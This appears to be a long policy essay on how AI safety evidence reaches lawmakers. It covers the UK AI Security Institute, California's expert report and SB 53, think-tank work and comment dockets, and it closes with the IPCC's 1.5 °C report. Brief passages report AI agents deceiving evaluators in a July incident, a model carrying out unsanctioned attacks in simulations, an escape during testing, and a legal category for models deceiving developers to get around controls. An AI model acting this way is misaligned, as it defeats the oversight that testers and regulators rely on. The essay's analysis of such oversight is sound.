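The Commons Business and Trade Committee has found the institute less responsive. In July it asked for a meeting that it needed to finish an inquiry into AI and the workforce. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained on 7 September that the institute had not confirmed a meeting for almost two months and had then proposed a date when members were away. The institute was dealing with the July incident and a change of department during that time, which may explain the delay, although it had answered a developer's announcement in a week.

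### Objections to the model

The institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The institute also cannot block a release, whatever it finds. In a Commons debate in May 2026, recorded by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that its pre-release work had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images, and raised the idea of mandatory vetting.

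Ministers have defended the arrangement by pointing to its results. One told the Lords, in another debate recorded by Westminster Brief, that developers respect the institute and "that is why it has early access". Events in spring 2026 partly support him, since the institute was testing Mythos while European officials were still asking for access. But his reply also implies that developers could withdraw access if they stopped respecting the institute. After the Hugging Face attack, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

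Dependence on goodwill could also make the institute reluctant to publish bad news, though there is little sign of that so far. It named the Anthropic and OpenAI models involved in the July incident within a week, and in September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. However, outsiders cannot see what it chose not to publish. Consent matters less for open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which anyone can test after release.

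The larger gap may be in what developers never offer for testing. AISI warned after July that capable agents used inside a company can cause harm before any release. A tester who receives a model only when it is nearly finished is late to assess that risk. The AI Office has had the opposite problem since August 2026, because it can legally demand access but has few finished tests to run.

Another objection is that an institute built around tests will favour risks that are easy to score. Cyberattacks suit testing especially well, because a model either takes over the simulated network or doesn't. The institute's best-known results of 2026 concern them. A gradual loss of human oversight and the effect of millions of conversations on public opinion are much harder to score. The institute has run large experiments on persuasion and published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to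 oversee, but neither gives officials a figure they can follow from month to month.

AISI says that time horizons are inexact, as is any single benchmark of capability, but that it uses them because they give a measure of autonomy from which it can draw trends. This is reasonable, but a minister is more likely to remember the doubling time than the caveat about precision.

Staff discovered the deception in the July incident by reviewing the full records of the runs, first with software and then by hand. The evaluation's scores would have shown only which agents solved the range. The incident suggests that an institute can find things it did not set out to measure if it keeps such records and has enough people to read them.

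## California's expert report and the law that followed it

On 29 September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI models by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Newsom thought the bill had too little evidence behind it.

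In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might prove as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. The same day he asked three experts to help provide that analysis: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He also promised to work with the Legislature "during its next session", according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024).

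The experts knew from that promise roughly when legislators could use their work. The session opened on 2 December. Nine days later, the three published a timetable in *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), with a draft due by the end of March and a final report by summer. They met both deadlines. The legislative dates below come mainly from FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

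| Date | Expert report | Legislature and governor |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom asks for expert help | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 7 January 2025 | | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| 18 March 2025 | Draft published | |
| 8 April 2025 | Comments close | |
| 28 May 2025 | | Senate passes SB 53, 37–0 |
| 17 June 2025 | Final report published | |
| 8 July 2025 | | Wiener expands SB 53 |
| 5 September 2025 | | Last amendments |
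| 12–13 September 2025 | | Assembly passes SB 53; Senate accepts the changes, 29–8 |
| 29 September 2025 | | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | | Law takes effect |

The final report appeared 88 days before the Legislature finished its work for the year. If it had come in late September, Wiener could have carried his bill over into 2026, the session's second year, but the law would probably have taken effect a year later.

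### A report without new experiments

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes most of its account of AI's capabilities and risks from the first International AI Safety Report. It adds what developers had published about their own models and draws policy lessons from older technologies, but includes no new tests. It argues that the science of evaluating AI is too immature for officials to rely on one kind of evidence in the way that medicine often relies on randomised trials. Its use of existing evidence also helps to explain how 23 authors could finish it in under nine months.

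The California report bases most of its argument on three historical cases. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public they encouraged doubt about it. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs. Oil companies behaved similarly over climate change. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company called such projections speculative. From these two cases, the report concludes that governments should make companies disclose what they know about risks and have somebody independent check it. It also concludes from the climate case that simulations can justify action before anyone has observed the harm.

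Bommasani and colleagues use the third case, the early internet, to support their argument about policy windows. Engineers designed the first networks for a small community whose members trusted each other. In the 1970s, researchers warned that security was weak. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count connected machines, and it compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day. By the time the internet became commercial, its insecure design was too entrenched to replace. Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI may still be at a stage where safety can be built into the design, and that this opportunity will not last indefinitely.

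Unlike Kingdon's windows, which close when politicians lose interest, these close when a technology becomes difficult to change. The internet is an imperfect guide to how fast that will happen with AI. Network protocols have lasted for decades, but AI developers replace their best models every few months, so a flaw in one generation of models need not be permanent. The argument is stronger for things that do persist, such as model weights people have already downloaded and an industry's habits of secrecy.

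Rules can become entrenched too. Besides its three main cases, the report briefly describes regulation that worked, covering pesticides, building codes and seat belts. It includes no case in which a government acted early and locked in a mistake, which is the other half of the evidence dilemma. Its advice to keep legal definitions easy to change partly addresses that risk.

The report Newsom received addresses what a state should do while nobody knows how fast AI will advance. It is not strictly a trajectory analysis, because it contains no forecast. It cites a finding that experts disagree about whether progress will be slow, rapid or extremely rapid.

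Unlike the report's lessons from tobacco, its technical evidence needed updating even during drafting. In February 2025 Anthropic warned that its next model might need stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons, and in May it applied them to Claude Opus 4. The final version of the report added this, although its list of leading models still dated from March.

### Comments on the draft

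The public had 21 days to comment, too little time for new research, so respondents had to rely on work they had already done. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), an advocacy group, cited its own 2024 paper on measuring AI. In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) drew on their existing work, including on liability and insurance. The working group received more than 60 submissions, and academics, businesses and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them. It summarised the objections without naming anyone, so outsiders can't tell whose comments led to which changes.

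Some respondents thought the draft was too hard on the industry. They argued that its comparison with tobacco was unfair because AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models. Others warned against overregulation or doubted that California had the expertise to oversee AI. Bommasani and colleagues replied that they did not attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers, and that it remained to be seen whether the developers' public commitments would bring real accountability.

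The available figures support both sides. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of openness, and their average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024 without any Californian law. But in the later edition they scored only 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society. Bommasani led both the index and the writing of the report, so the case for transparency rests partly on evidence he had prepared before Newsom requested the report.

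Some respondents asked the authors to define an incident precisely and to link disclosure more clearly to accountability. Some academics fear "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents and change nothing. The authors accepted that disclosure does not guarantee accountability, but argued that public information lets journalists, researchers and governments apply pressure. In the final version, they put more emphasis on disclosures that somebody can act on. They also sharpened their criticism of thresholds based on computing power, which had divided respondents, and acknowledged that compulsory disclosure could conflict with free-speech law.

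The report's broadest reply to worries about cost was that AI companies disclose so little that they could reveal more with hardly any harm to security, privacy or trade secrets. That is plausible for documents companies already write for their own use, but less convincing for outside audits, which somebody has to carry out and pay for.

### The recommendations and the text of SB 53

The authors did not endorse any particular bill, so comparing their principles with a statute takes some interpretation. The right-hand column is based on the second of two analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which describes the bill as last amended.

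| Subject | The report's advice | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Disclose sources of training data, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects after it | Large developers publish a safety framework, including security practices, and summaries of risk assessments |
| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting contractors, and reports of dangers that break no law | Protects reports of such dangers, but only by certain employees |
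| Incident reporting | Start with a narrow definition; compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Adopts both; developers have 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Third-party assessment | Protect independent researchers and verify developers' claims | Large developers disclose how they use outside assessors |
| Thresholds | Avoid relying on computing power alone or generic measures of company size; allow for updates | Uses computing power and revenue, with a yearly review |

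SB 53 follows the report most closely on safety practices. It adds nothing on where training data comes from or on how people use models after release, the area where developers had scored worst. A separate 2024 law partly covers training data. The report also stressed the risks of models that companies use internally. The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of those risks. The final text instead requires them to send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months.

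On whistleblowers, legislators accepted the argument that a practice can be dangerous without being illegal. But the law protects only employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, and a late amendment removed contractors. The expert report had not taken a firm position on contractors, noting that covering them would improve accountability but cost developers more.

Legislators followed the advice to define incidents narrowly, perhaps too narrowly. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, if it hurt nobody, would probably count only if it fit this fourth kind.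 The expert report recommended incident reporting partly to discover unexpected dangers, which near misses can reveal as well as disasters.

SB 53 follows the report least on third-party assessment. In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added annual audits of whether developers follow their own protocols, and presented this as carrying out the report's advice. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, but the September amendments removed them. Bommasani and colleagues had put more weight on a safe harbour for independent researchers, whom companies can ban for testing a model's safety without permission. SB 53 doesn't include that either, although it would probably have cost developers less than audits.

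The law departs furthest from the experts' advice in its thresholds. Some basic duties apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The fuller duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. The experts had cautioned against generic measures of company size because small firms can build influential and risky models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the bill's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators acknowledged that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

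### How far the report shaped the law

Nearly everyone involved credited the report. The California Governor's Office said in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law builds on the report's recommendations. Wiener's office wrote in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the bill "enacts recommendations" of the working group. Li, Chayes and Cuéllar were more careful, saying that it "moves us towards" their principles. The Legislature also named the report in the bill's findings as evidence of the advances in AI that the law was meant to address, which is a firmer sign of influence than a minister's foreword.

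The sequence of events supports them too. SB 53 reached the Legislature five months before the final report, but MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) describes the early version as largely a whistleblower bill, which disappointed people who wanted SB 1047's reporting and auditing requirements back. Wiener added the requirements for safety protocols and incident reports three weeks after the working group finished. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said at the time that the new provisions drew on the experts' recommendations.

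But several of these ideas were older than the report. Wiener had put safety protocols and audits into SB 1047, and many leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. SB 53's requirement to publish one therefore added fairly little to what those companies were doing, and Anthropic supported the bill.

The report's influence is also hard to separate from the governor's. He had commissioned it and could veto the next bill, so legislators had good reason to follow and cite it as a guide to what he might sign, whatever they thought of its evidence. In hearing testimony recorded by CalMatters, Adam Billen, a supporter of the bill, credited the working group but also said that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. Federal politics added pressure. Newsom's office pointed to the lack of a national law,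 and MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) reported that Congress was again discussing a federal ban on state AI rules.

A better test is what happened to the report's advice that would have required companies to do more than they already did. The Assembly committee explained that legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped the audits and the contractors, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. San Francisco Public Press investigated the late changes and found that Wiener could not recall key details of them that November. The committee withheld any direct correspondence with his office, so the public record doesn't show who asked for which changes.

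Newsom's objection to SB 1047 had little effect on SB 53. He had criticised SB 1047 for singling out the largest and most expensive models, but a year later he signed SB 53, which did the same. The main difference was that SB 53 mostly requires developers to explain their precautions, whereas SB 1047 would have prescribed some precautions and forbidden certain releases. The report gave respectable grounds for that change and probably determined when SB 53 became a safety bill, though negotiation seems to have determined how demanding the bill was.

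The expert report also recommended laws that generate evidence for later decisions, and legislators followed this advice. From 1 January 2027, the state must send the Legislature yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, and its technology department must advise on whether the definitions of covered models and developers still make sense. The first summaries and advice are due less than four weeks after the 2027–28 session opens, early enough for legislators to use them in that year's bills.

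## Think tanks that keep evidence and proposals ready

California's governor asked experts for the state's report, and they knew roughly when legislators would want it. Most think tanks get no such request. They prepare material at their own expense, guess which decision it will suit, and then have to persuade an official to look at it.

### What outside groups prepare

Some groups draft legal text that a legislator can put into a bill with little change. Others write briefings that give an official the options and a recommendation in a few pages. A blueprint sets out a rule that has no chance of passing yet. Groups can also keep specialists available to answer officials' questions, which is a small version of standing rapid-response capacity.

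In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone argues for drafting regulation before governments want it. She advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. Governments' interest in AI safety dropped sharply between the Bletchley summit of 2023 and the Paris summit of early 2025, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about it. Whittlestone expects interest to rise and fall, and thinks an incident could revive it. In the meantime, groups can propose measures that officials also want for other reasons, such as better preparation for cyberattacks on infrastructure, as long as they are honest about their purpose.

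Incidents of the kind she had in mind occurred in the summer of 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, Soares reported that American lawmakers were proposing an AI "kill switch". California's vetoed SB 1047 had contained a similar requirement. The lawmakers may not have borrowed from it, but its text had been available for two years. Anyone reviving it would need to check whether it covers an escape during testing, because it was not written for that case.

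Several American organisations keep material ready in different ways. gabsherm lists Georgetown's CSET, RAND and the Future of Life Institute among the groups that have produced congressional testimony, analysis or draft legislative frameworks. CSET maintains data, such as its collection of AI governance documents. RAND runs several research centres that federal agencies sponsor for years at a time. American procurement rules encourage these long relationships partly so that the sponsoring agency can get quick answers. A think tank that depends on grants for particular reports will find it harder to keep staff free for questions nobody has asked yet.

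The Future of Life Institute also publishes a newsletter every two weeks for people who follow the AI Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November 2026, covered an official meeting held eight days earlier. At a fortnightly rate, the newsletter would have taken more than four years to reach that edition. Readers who need to comment on a new guideline can use it to see what the Commission has already done.

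It is harder to tell how quickly think tanks answer officials, because their fastest work is often a phone call or a private memo that leaves no public record. A long list of publications is therefore weak evidence that a think tank responds quickly.

### Two efforts aimed at August 2026

Pour Demain, a think tank that works in Switzerland and Brussels, examined whether the AI Office would have enough people to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. According to Christoph, the think tank found the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

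How far the Office is from that target depends on who counts as a supervisor. Its safety and compliance teams had 72 people in July 2026, and the 38 posts that the Commission requested for 2027 would bring them to 110. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the nonprofit SaferAI, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, so the new posts would bring that number to about 73. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission had also advertised about 40 contract positions in two of the Office's units, though some of these may be among the 38.

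The Commission therefore moved toward what Pour Demain recommended, but it had its own reasons to want more staff for its new duties. On the more generous count, its budget request would fill 38 of the 88 missing posts.

A staffing target for 2030 also depends more on budget dates than on 2 August 2026, first for the EU's 2027 budget and then for the seven-year budget that starts in 2028. The period before August was a good time to draw attention to the estimate, which should stay useful through both negotiations. It may need revising, because the Digital Omnibus gave the Office more to supervise, including AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model.

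SaferAI helped organise the second effort, a letter from researchers and civil society groups to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Henna Virkkunen. The signatories asked them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the whole regime would lose credibility unless the Commission imposed penalties where appropriate. Touzet told Soares that the organisers wanted this on record before the first decisions and "not as after-the-fact criticism". She expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. That period ends between November 2026 and February 2027.

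She also saw cyber risks as one possible starting point, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because they had not yet produced a visible "warning shot".

The letter's usefulness depended mainly on its timing. The Commission was about to gain powers over companies that are mostly American, shortly after President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American firms over an €890 million fine for Google. Officials who wanted to act may have valued public support as much as any argument in the letter. SaferAI also had its own interest in enforcement, because it belongs to the Commission's CBRN testing consortium and active enforcement could create more demand for such testing.

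The Commission sent its first information requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. The requests were titled "Simple request for information" and included extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* adds that the Commission asked how companies stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and what they do with outside evaluators' recommendations.

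On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and added that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. ECO reported that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information.

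The Commission used its powers early, as the signatories had wanted, but chose the mildest of them. It also questioned dozens of companies about training data and copyright, which spread its effort more widely than Touzet had advised.

None of this shows that the letter changed a decision. After a year of talks with providers, the Office already knew whom to question, and the July incidents gave it an obvious reason to act. The letter may matter more if enforcement turns out to be weak, because the signatories can then show that they asked for more in time. By late November, according to Uuk, civil society organisations, possibly including the signatories, were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

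### The evidence in American comment dockets

When an American agency proposes a rule, outside groups can submit comments until a set date, and the agency must consider them before it issues the final rule. An open letter, by contrast, may never get an answer. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied what evidence people submit in these comments when the subject is AI.

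The researchers searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets contained 13,698 comments, including 146 that they had to obtain through freedom-of-information requests. They removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and then duplicates and files without usable text. That left 2,664 substantive comments.

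The researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. They checked its output against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. About four-fifths of the citations the model extracted matched theirs, and it found between 81% and 90% of those they had marked, depending on the type, so the totals are approximate.

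The researchers then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government material and websites, mostly with fixed rules and searches of academic databases. Claude Opus 5 looked up 2,714 citations that the rules could not classify, and the researchers kept only the half for which it reported high confidence. They checked 623 of those by hand and found 620 correct. Of the 26,540 citations in the final count, 54% were to websites and 20% to research articles.

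The table compares commenters with businesses that wrote comments of the same length. A value of 2 means twice as many citations.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 |

The difference between trade associations and businesses in citing research articles could easily be due to chance. The university figure is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 4.6 to 14.6, but even 4.6 is a large difference. Civil society groups, which include many think tanks, cited more of every kind of source. Trade associations relied more on legal and government sources than the firms they often represent did.

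Tran and colleagues looked for "information capture", in which well-resourced companies gain an advantage by flooding a regulator with technical material. They found little sign of it in the comments alone, which is only partly reassuring. A developer can describe its own tests without citing anything, and a count of citations would miss that information. Companies can also reach officials in other ways, such as lobbying and congressional testimony.

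Of the 4,451 research citations whose status the researchers could establish, 1,867 (41.9%) were to preprints, papers that have not yet passed peer review. The rest were to peer-reviewed work. After adjusting for comment length and differences between individual organisations, the researchers found that no type of commenter relied on preprints more than another. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 had later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication.

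A group that waited for peer review before citing AI research would often miss the closing date or cite results about old models. Citing preprints avoids this, but it gives agencies many findings that nobody has independently reviewed. A think tank could reduce that problem with little effort by recording which of the preprints it cites have since passed review, failed to replicate or gone out of date.

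### Who cites their own work

More than half of the 779 commenters in the analysis of self-citation cited their own organisation's work or website at least once. The 38 commenters who did so most, the top 5%, made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (54.8%). They averaged 55 each, compared with about 4 for the other commenters who cited themselves. The 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions.

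Tran and colleagues consider this concentration a possible risk because a few organisations that repeatedly submit their own evidence could narrow what a regulator sees. It could also reflect preparation. When a comment period lasts a few weeks, an organisation with years of relevant work will naturally cite it, as the Center for Democracy & Technology did in California. The count doesn't show whether an organisation cites its own work because it did the best research on a question or because it ignores everyone else's. An agency could find out by asking commenters to include the strongest evidence against their position.

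In their discussion, Tran and colleagues write that businesses cite their own research most often, but their figures suggest that universities do. University commenters contributed to 40% of the research works they cited, compared with 16% for businesses. Preprints made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure comes from only 117 citations.

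They also borrow two roles from the American political scientist Roger Pielke. An issue advocate uses evidence to narrow the choice to a favoured policy, while an honest broker tries to widen the range of options. They see civil society groups as honest brokers because the groups cite many kinds of source, and businesses as issue advocates. The data don't establish this, because a group can cite court cases, government statistics and journal articles in support of a single policy, and the researchers did not record which options each comment favoured.

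They could not measure influence either, because many of the dockets have not led to a rule. For evidence on influence, they cite a 2026 study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting to show a court that they considered the objections while keeping their freedom to decide.

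A mention in the preamble to a final rule is weak evidence that a think tank's comment influenced the rule. Even if the text did change, others may have asked for the same change. A comment can still be useful without changing the rule, because it puts evidence on a public record that later rule-makers, courts and journalists can consult.

### Finished drafts, access and trust

Some American advocates think AI policy researchers write too many reports and too few bills. Officials have little time, they argue, and a long report on the merits of monitoring computing power leaves somebody else to choose an option, find a legal basis and write the clauses. The idea can lose its meaning or its sponsor at each step. A three-page draft bill spares officials most of that work, and professional legislative drafters can correct its form.

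Drafting a bill also exposes problems that a report can miss. A report can recommend "a new oversight body" without saying which department would run it, but a bill to create an AI safety regulator has to name one. Its drafters might consider the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which already works on AI, and then learn that it sets standards and does not regulate.

A finished draft also has drawbacks. It commits its authors to one option, perhaps before the evidence can support it, and it goes out of date whenever the surrounding law changes. Drafting a measure also doesn't show whether it will work. The EU's "nudification" ban is written, for example, but officials still need evidence on which safeguards work.

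The main reply to the advocates is that documents matter less than who delivers them. gabsherm argues that members of Congress take cues from people they already trust, often their own staff, before turning to outside experts. Groups that have spent years getting to know those staff are heard first when there is a chance to change policy. On this view, a think tank should circulate short proposals well before a crisis, so that officials remember them when the problem becomes urgent. Industry has a large head start, with more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI by gabsherm's count.

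A 2025 study by Alexander Furnas and others, cited by Tran and colleagues, supports the point about trust. It looked at US congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties, and found that only 5% of the scientific papers they cited were cited by both sides. The two sides may work on different subjects, which would explain part of the gap, but evidently a paper's quality is not enough for it to reach everyone.

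The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, the federal body whose recommendations Congress used after the SolarWinds hack, had both written proposals and access to lawmakers. Congress created it in 2018 and gave seats to four of its own members. In March 2020 the commission published more than 80 recommendations, and its staff drafted legislative text for many of them.

The commission's first large success did not depend on the hack, because both chambers of Congress passed the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021 in the second week of December 2020, days before the hack became public. The act included about two dozen of the commission's recommendations. One of the best known was the post of National Cyber Director, which Section 1752 created. Congress passes a defence bill like this every year, so the commission's members knew in advance which bill could include their proposals,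 and they had the seats in Congress to add them.

gabsherm says that roughly 80% of the recommendations were implemented within five years, but does not define "implemented". The commission is in any case a poor test of drafts against access, because it had plenty of both. A better test would compare groups that had ready text but no contacts with groups that had contacts but no text.

A think tank can build contacts with officials by asking them to comment on an early draft. The group learns about their constraints, and they see that it can help them. Contacts take longer to build than documents take to write, and they are easier to lose because staff change jobs and governments close advisory bodies. It therefore helps if a newly appointed official can understand the draft without knowing its history. Some advocates argue that political will is scarcer than research of any kind.

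The AI Act gives a few outsiders regular access through its Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups. According to Uuk, the forum met for the second time on 16 November 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe for the non-commercial side and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata for the commercial side. The AI Office briefed members on its enforcement work and on recent developments in capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The chair and vice-chair of the scientific panel also attended. A think tank with a seat can learn what officials will need next well before they publish a request for comments, while groups outside the forum have to rely on members to pass the information on.

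## Two older cases: the 1.5 °C climate report and Britain's dormant pandemic studies

Most efforts to prepare evidence for AI policy are too recent for anyone to know how much they achieved. Two older efforts, in climate science and medicine, are complete. In 2015 governments asked for a scientific report, due in 2018, on a temperature limit that few researchers had studied. In 2012 a British funder paid for studies of pandemic influenza that would lie dormant until an outbreak, and in 2020 researchers adapted most of them for COVID-19. Unlike the climate scientists, the pandemic researchers couldn't know when their work would be needed.

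### The request from Paris

At the Paris climate conference of December 2015, governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to "pursue efforts" to limit it to 1.5 °C. They also invited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming and the emission pathways leading to it. According to Climate Home News, the lower limit surprised many observers, and even negotiators.

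The IPCC reviews published research and has no money to commission more, so other people had to do the studies first. Researchers had studied the effects of 2 °C and even 4 °C of warming, but hardly ever 1.5 °C. In *Realizing the impacts of a 1.5 °C warmer world* (2016), Mitchell, James and colleagues blamed this gap on a widespread assumption that 2 °C was the lowest warming anyone could realistically achieve.

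Horizon scanning could have shown funders the lack of research on 1.5 °C up to five years before Paris. Developing countries and those most at risk had long wanted the lower limit, as Pidcock (2016) noted for the website Carbon Brief. At the Cancún conference of 2010, governments recognised the need to consider it in a review that ran from 2013 to 2015. Tschakert (2015), an IPCC author who took part in the review's meetings with governments, describes them in *1.5°C or 2°C*. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the research gap came up repeatedly in those meetings. But funders would have had to support work on a limit that many experts thought out of reach, which may be why so few did.

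| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2010 | Governments agree to review the 2 °C goal and consider 1.5 °C |
| December 2015 | Governments ask the IPCC for a report on 1.5 °C |
| July 2016 | Climate modellers submit the design of HAPPI, an experiment for the report |
| February 2017 | A journal publishes the final design |
| April 2018 | Expected cut-off for papers that the IPCC could include |
| October 2018 | The IPCC publishes its report |

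### An experiment designed for the report

Mitchell, AchutaRao and colleagues (2017), in *Half a degree additional warming, prognosis and projected impacts (HAPPI)*, explain why they needed a new experiment. Climate modellers usually start with a scenario of future emissions and calculate the warming that follows. In the lowest scenario then in common use, models produced from about 0.9 °C to 2.3 °C of warming. That range includes both 1.5 °C and 2 °C, so modellers could learn little from the results about the difference between the two limits.

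Researchers can instead pick the years in which a simulation passes 1.5 °C. But the simulated climate stays near that temperature only briefly, and models reach it at different dates, when other influences such as the state of the ozone layer also differ. This makes it hard to tell which changes in the weather come from the extra warming.

HAPPI's designers fixed the temperature and left the date open. They asked modelling centres to simulate three decades:

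- 2006–2015, with the conditions observed at the time
- a similar decade in a world 1.5 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times
- a similar decade in a world 2 °C warmer

For the two warmer decades, they took the sea temperatures observed in 2006–2015 and added the extra warming that 23 existing models projected. The lowest emissions scenario happened to produce an average warming of 1.55 °C by the end of the century, which they judged close enough to 1.5 °C. No scenario matched 2 °C, so they combined the lowest (weighted 41%) with the next lowest (59%) to reach 2.05 °C, exactly half a degree more. With sea temperatures set in advance, the models had to simulate only the atmosphere, which took much less computing time and allowed many more runs.

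They needed many runs because rare weather often does the most damage. Each centre would simulate each decade 50 to 100 times, changing only the initial weather, and so obtain 500 to 1,000 years of data. Consider a heatwave with a 1% chance of occurring in any year. The chance of seeing at least one in a single ten-year run is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.10, or 10%.

In 1,000 simulated years, a modeller would expect about ten such heatwaves and could compare that number with the number in a warmer world. This calculation is slightly too optimistic, because all the runs share the same ten-year pattern of sea temperatures. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this matters in the tropics, where the weather depends heavily on El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific.

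They expected nine models to contribute nearly 61,000 simulated years to the three core experiments, about half of them from one model. Extra runs would test their shortcuts, such as fixing the ocean temperatures in advance. They also planned to supply data in a format already used by researchers who model crops, water supplies and human health, so those teams could start quickly.

The final design appeared 14 months after the Paris conference and about 14 months before the expected cut-off for papers. Anyone who waited for it would have had a tight schedule, but a draft had been public since August 2016. Until the cut-off, outside researchers who used the data had to offer the core team co-authorship. This gave modelling centres a reason to share results before they had finished analysing them.

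### What the report achieved

The IPCC published *Global Warming of 1.5 °C* in October 2018, the year governments had set for it, and used HAPPI results in its chapter on impacts. The report found substantial differences between the two limits. For example, it used research other than HAPPI to project that 70–90% of warm-water coral reefs would disappear at 1.5 °C and more than 99% at 2 °C.

Governments responded unevenly. At the climate conference in Katowice two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait opposed a text welcoming the report, and the conference welcomed only its "timely completion". British ministers explicitly cited the IPCC's findings when they asked their climate advisers, within days of publication, whether to tighten the national target. In 2019 Parliament adopted the goal of net zero emissions by 2050. Protests and party politics also pushed Britain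 in that direction.

### Did a political target redirect the science?

The British geographer Mike Hulme objected to the request less than two months after Paris. In *1.5C and climate research after the Paris Agreement*, Hulme (2016) doubted that researchers could do the necessary studies and the IPCC could assess them within 30 months. He also expected the effects of an extra half degree on particular places to "get lost in the noise" of complicated natural and social systems. He suggested that the IPCC could legitimately reply that it could not yet write such a report.

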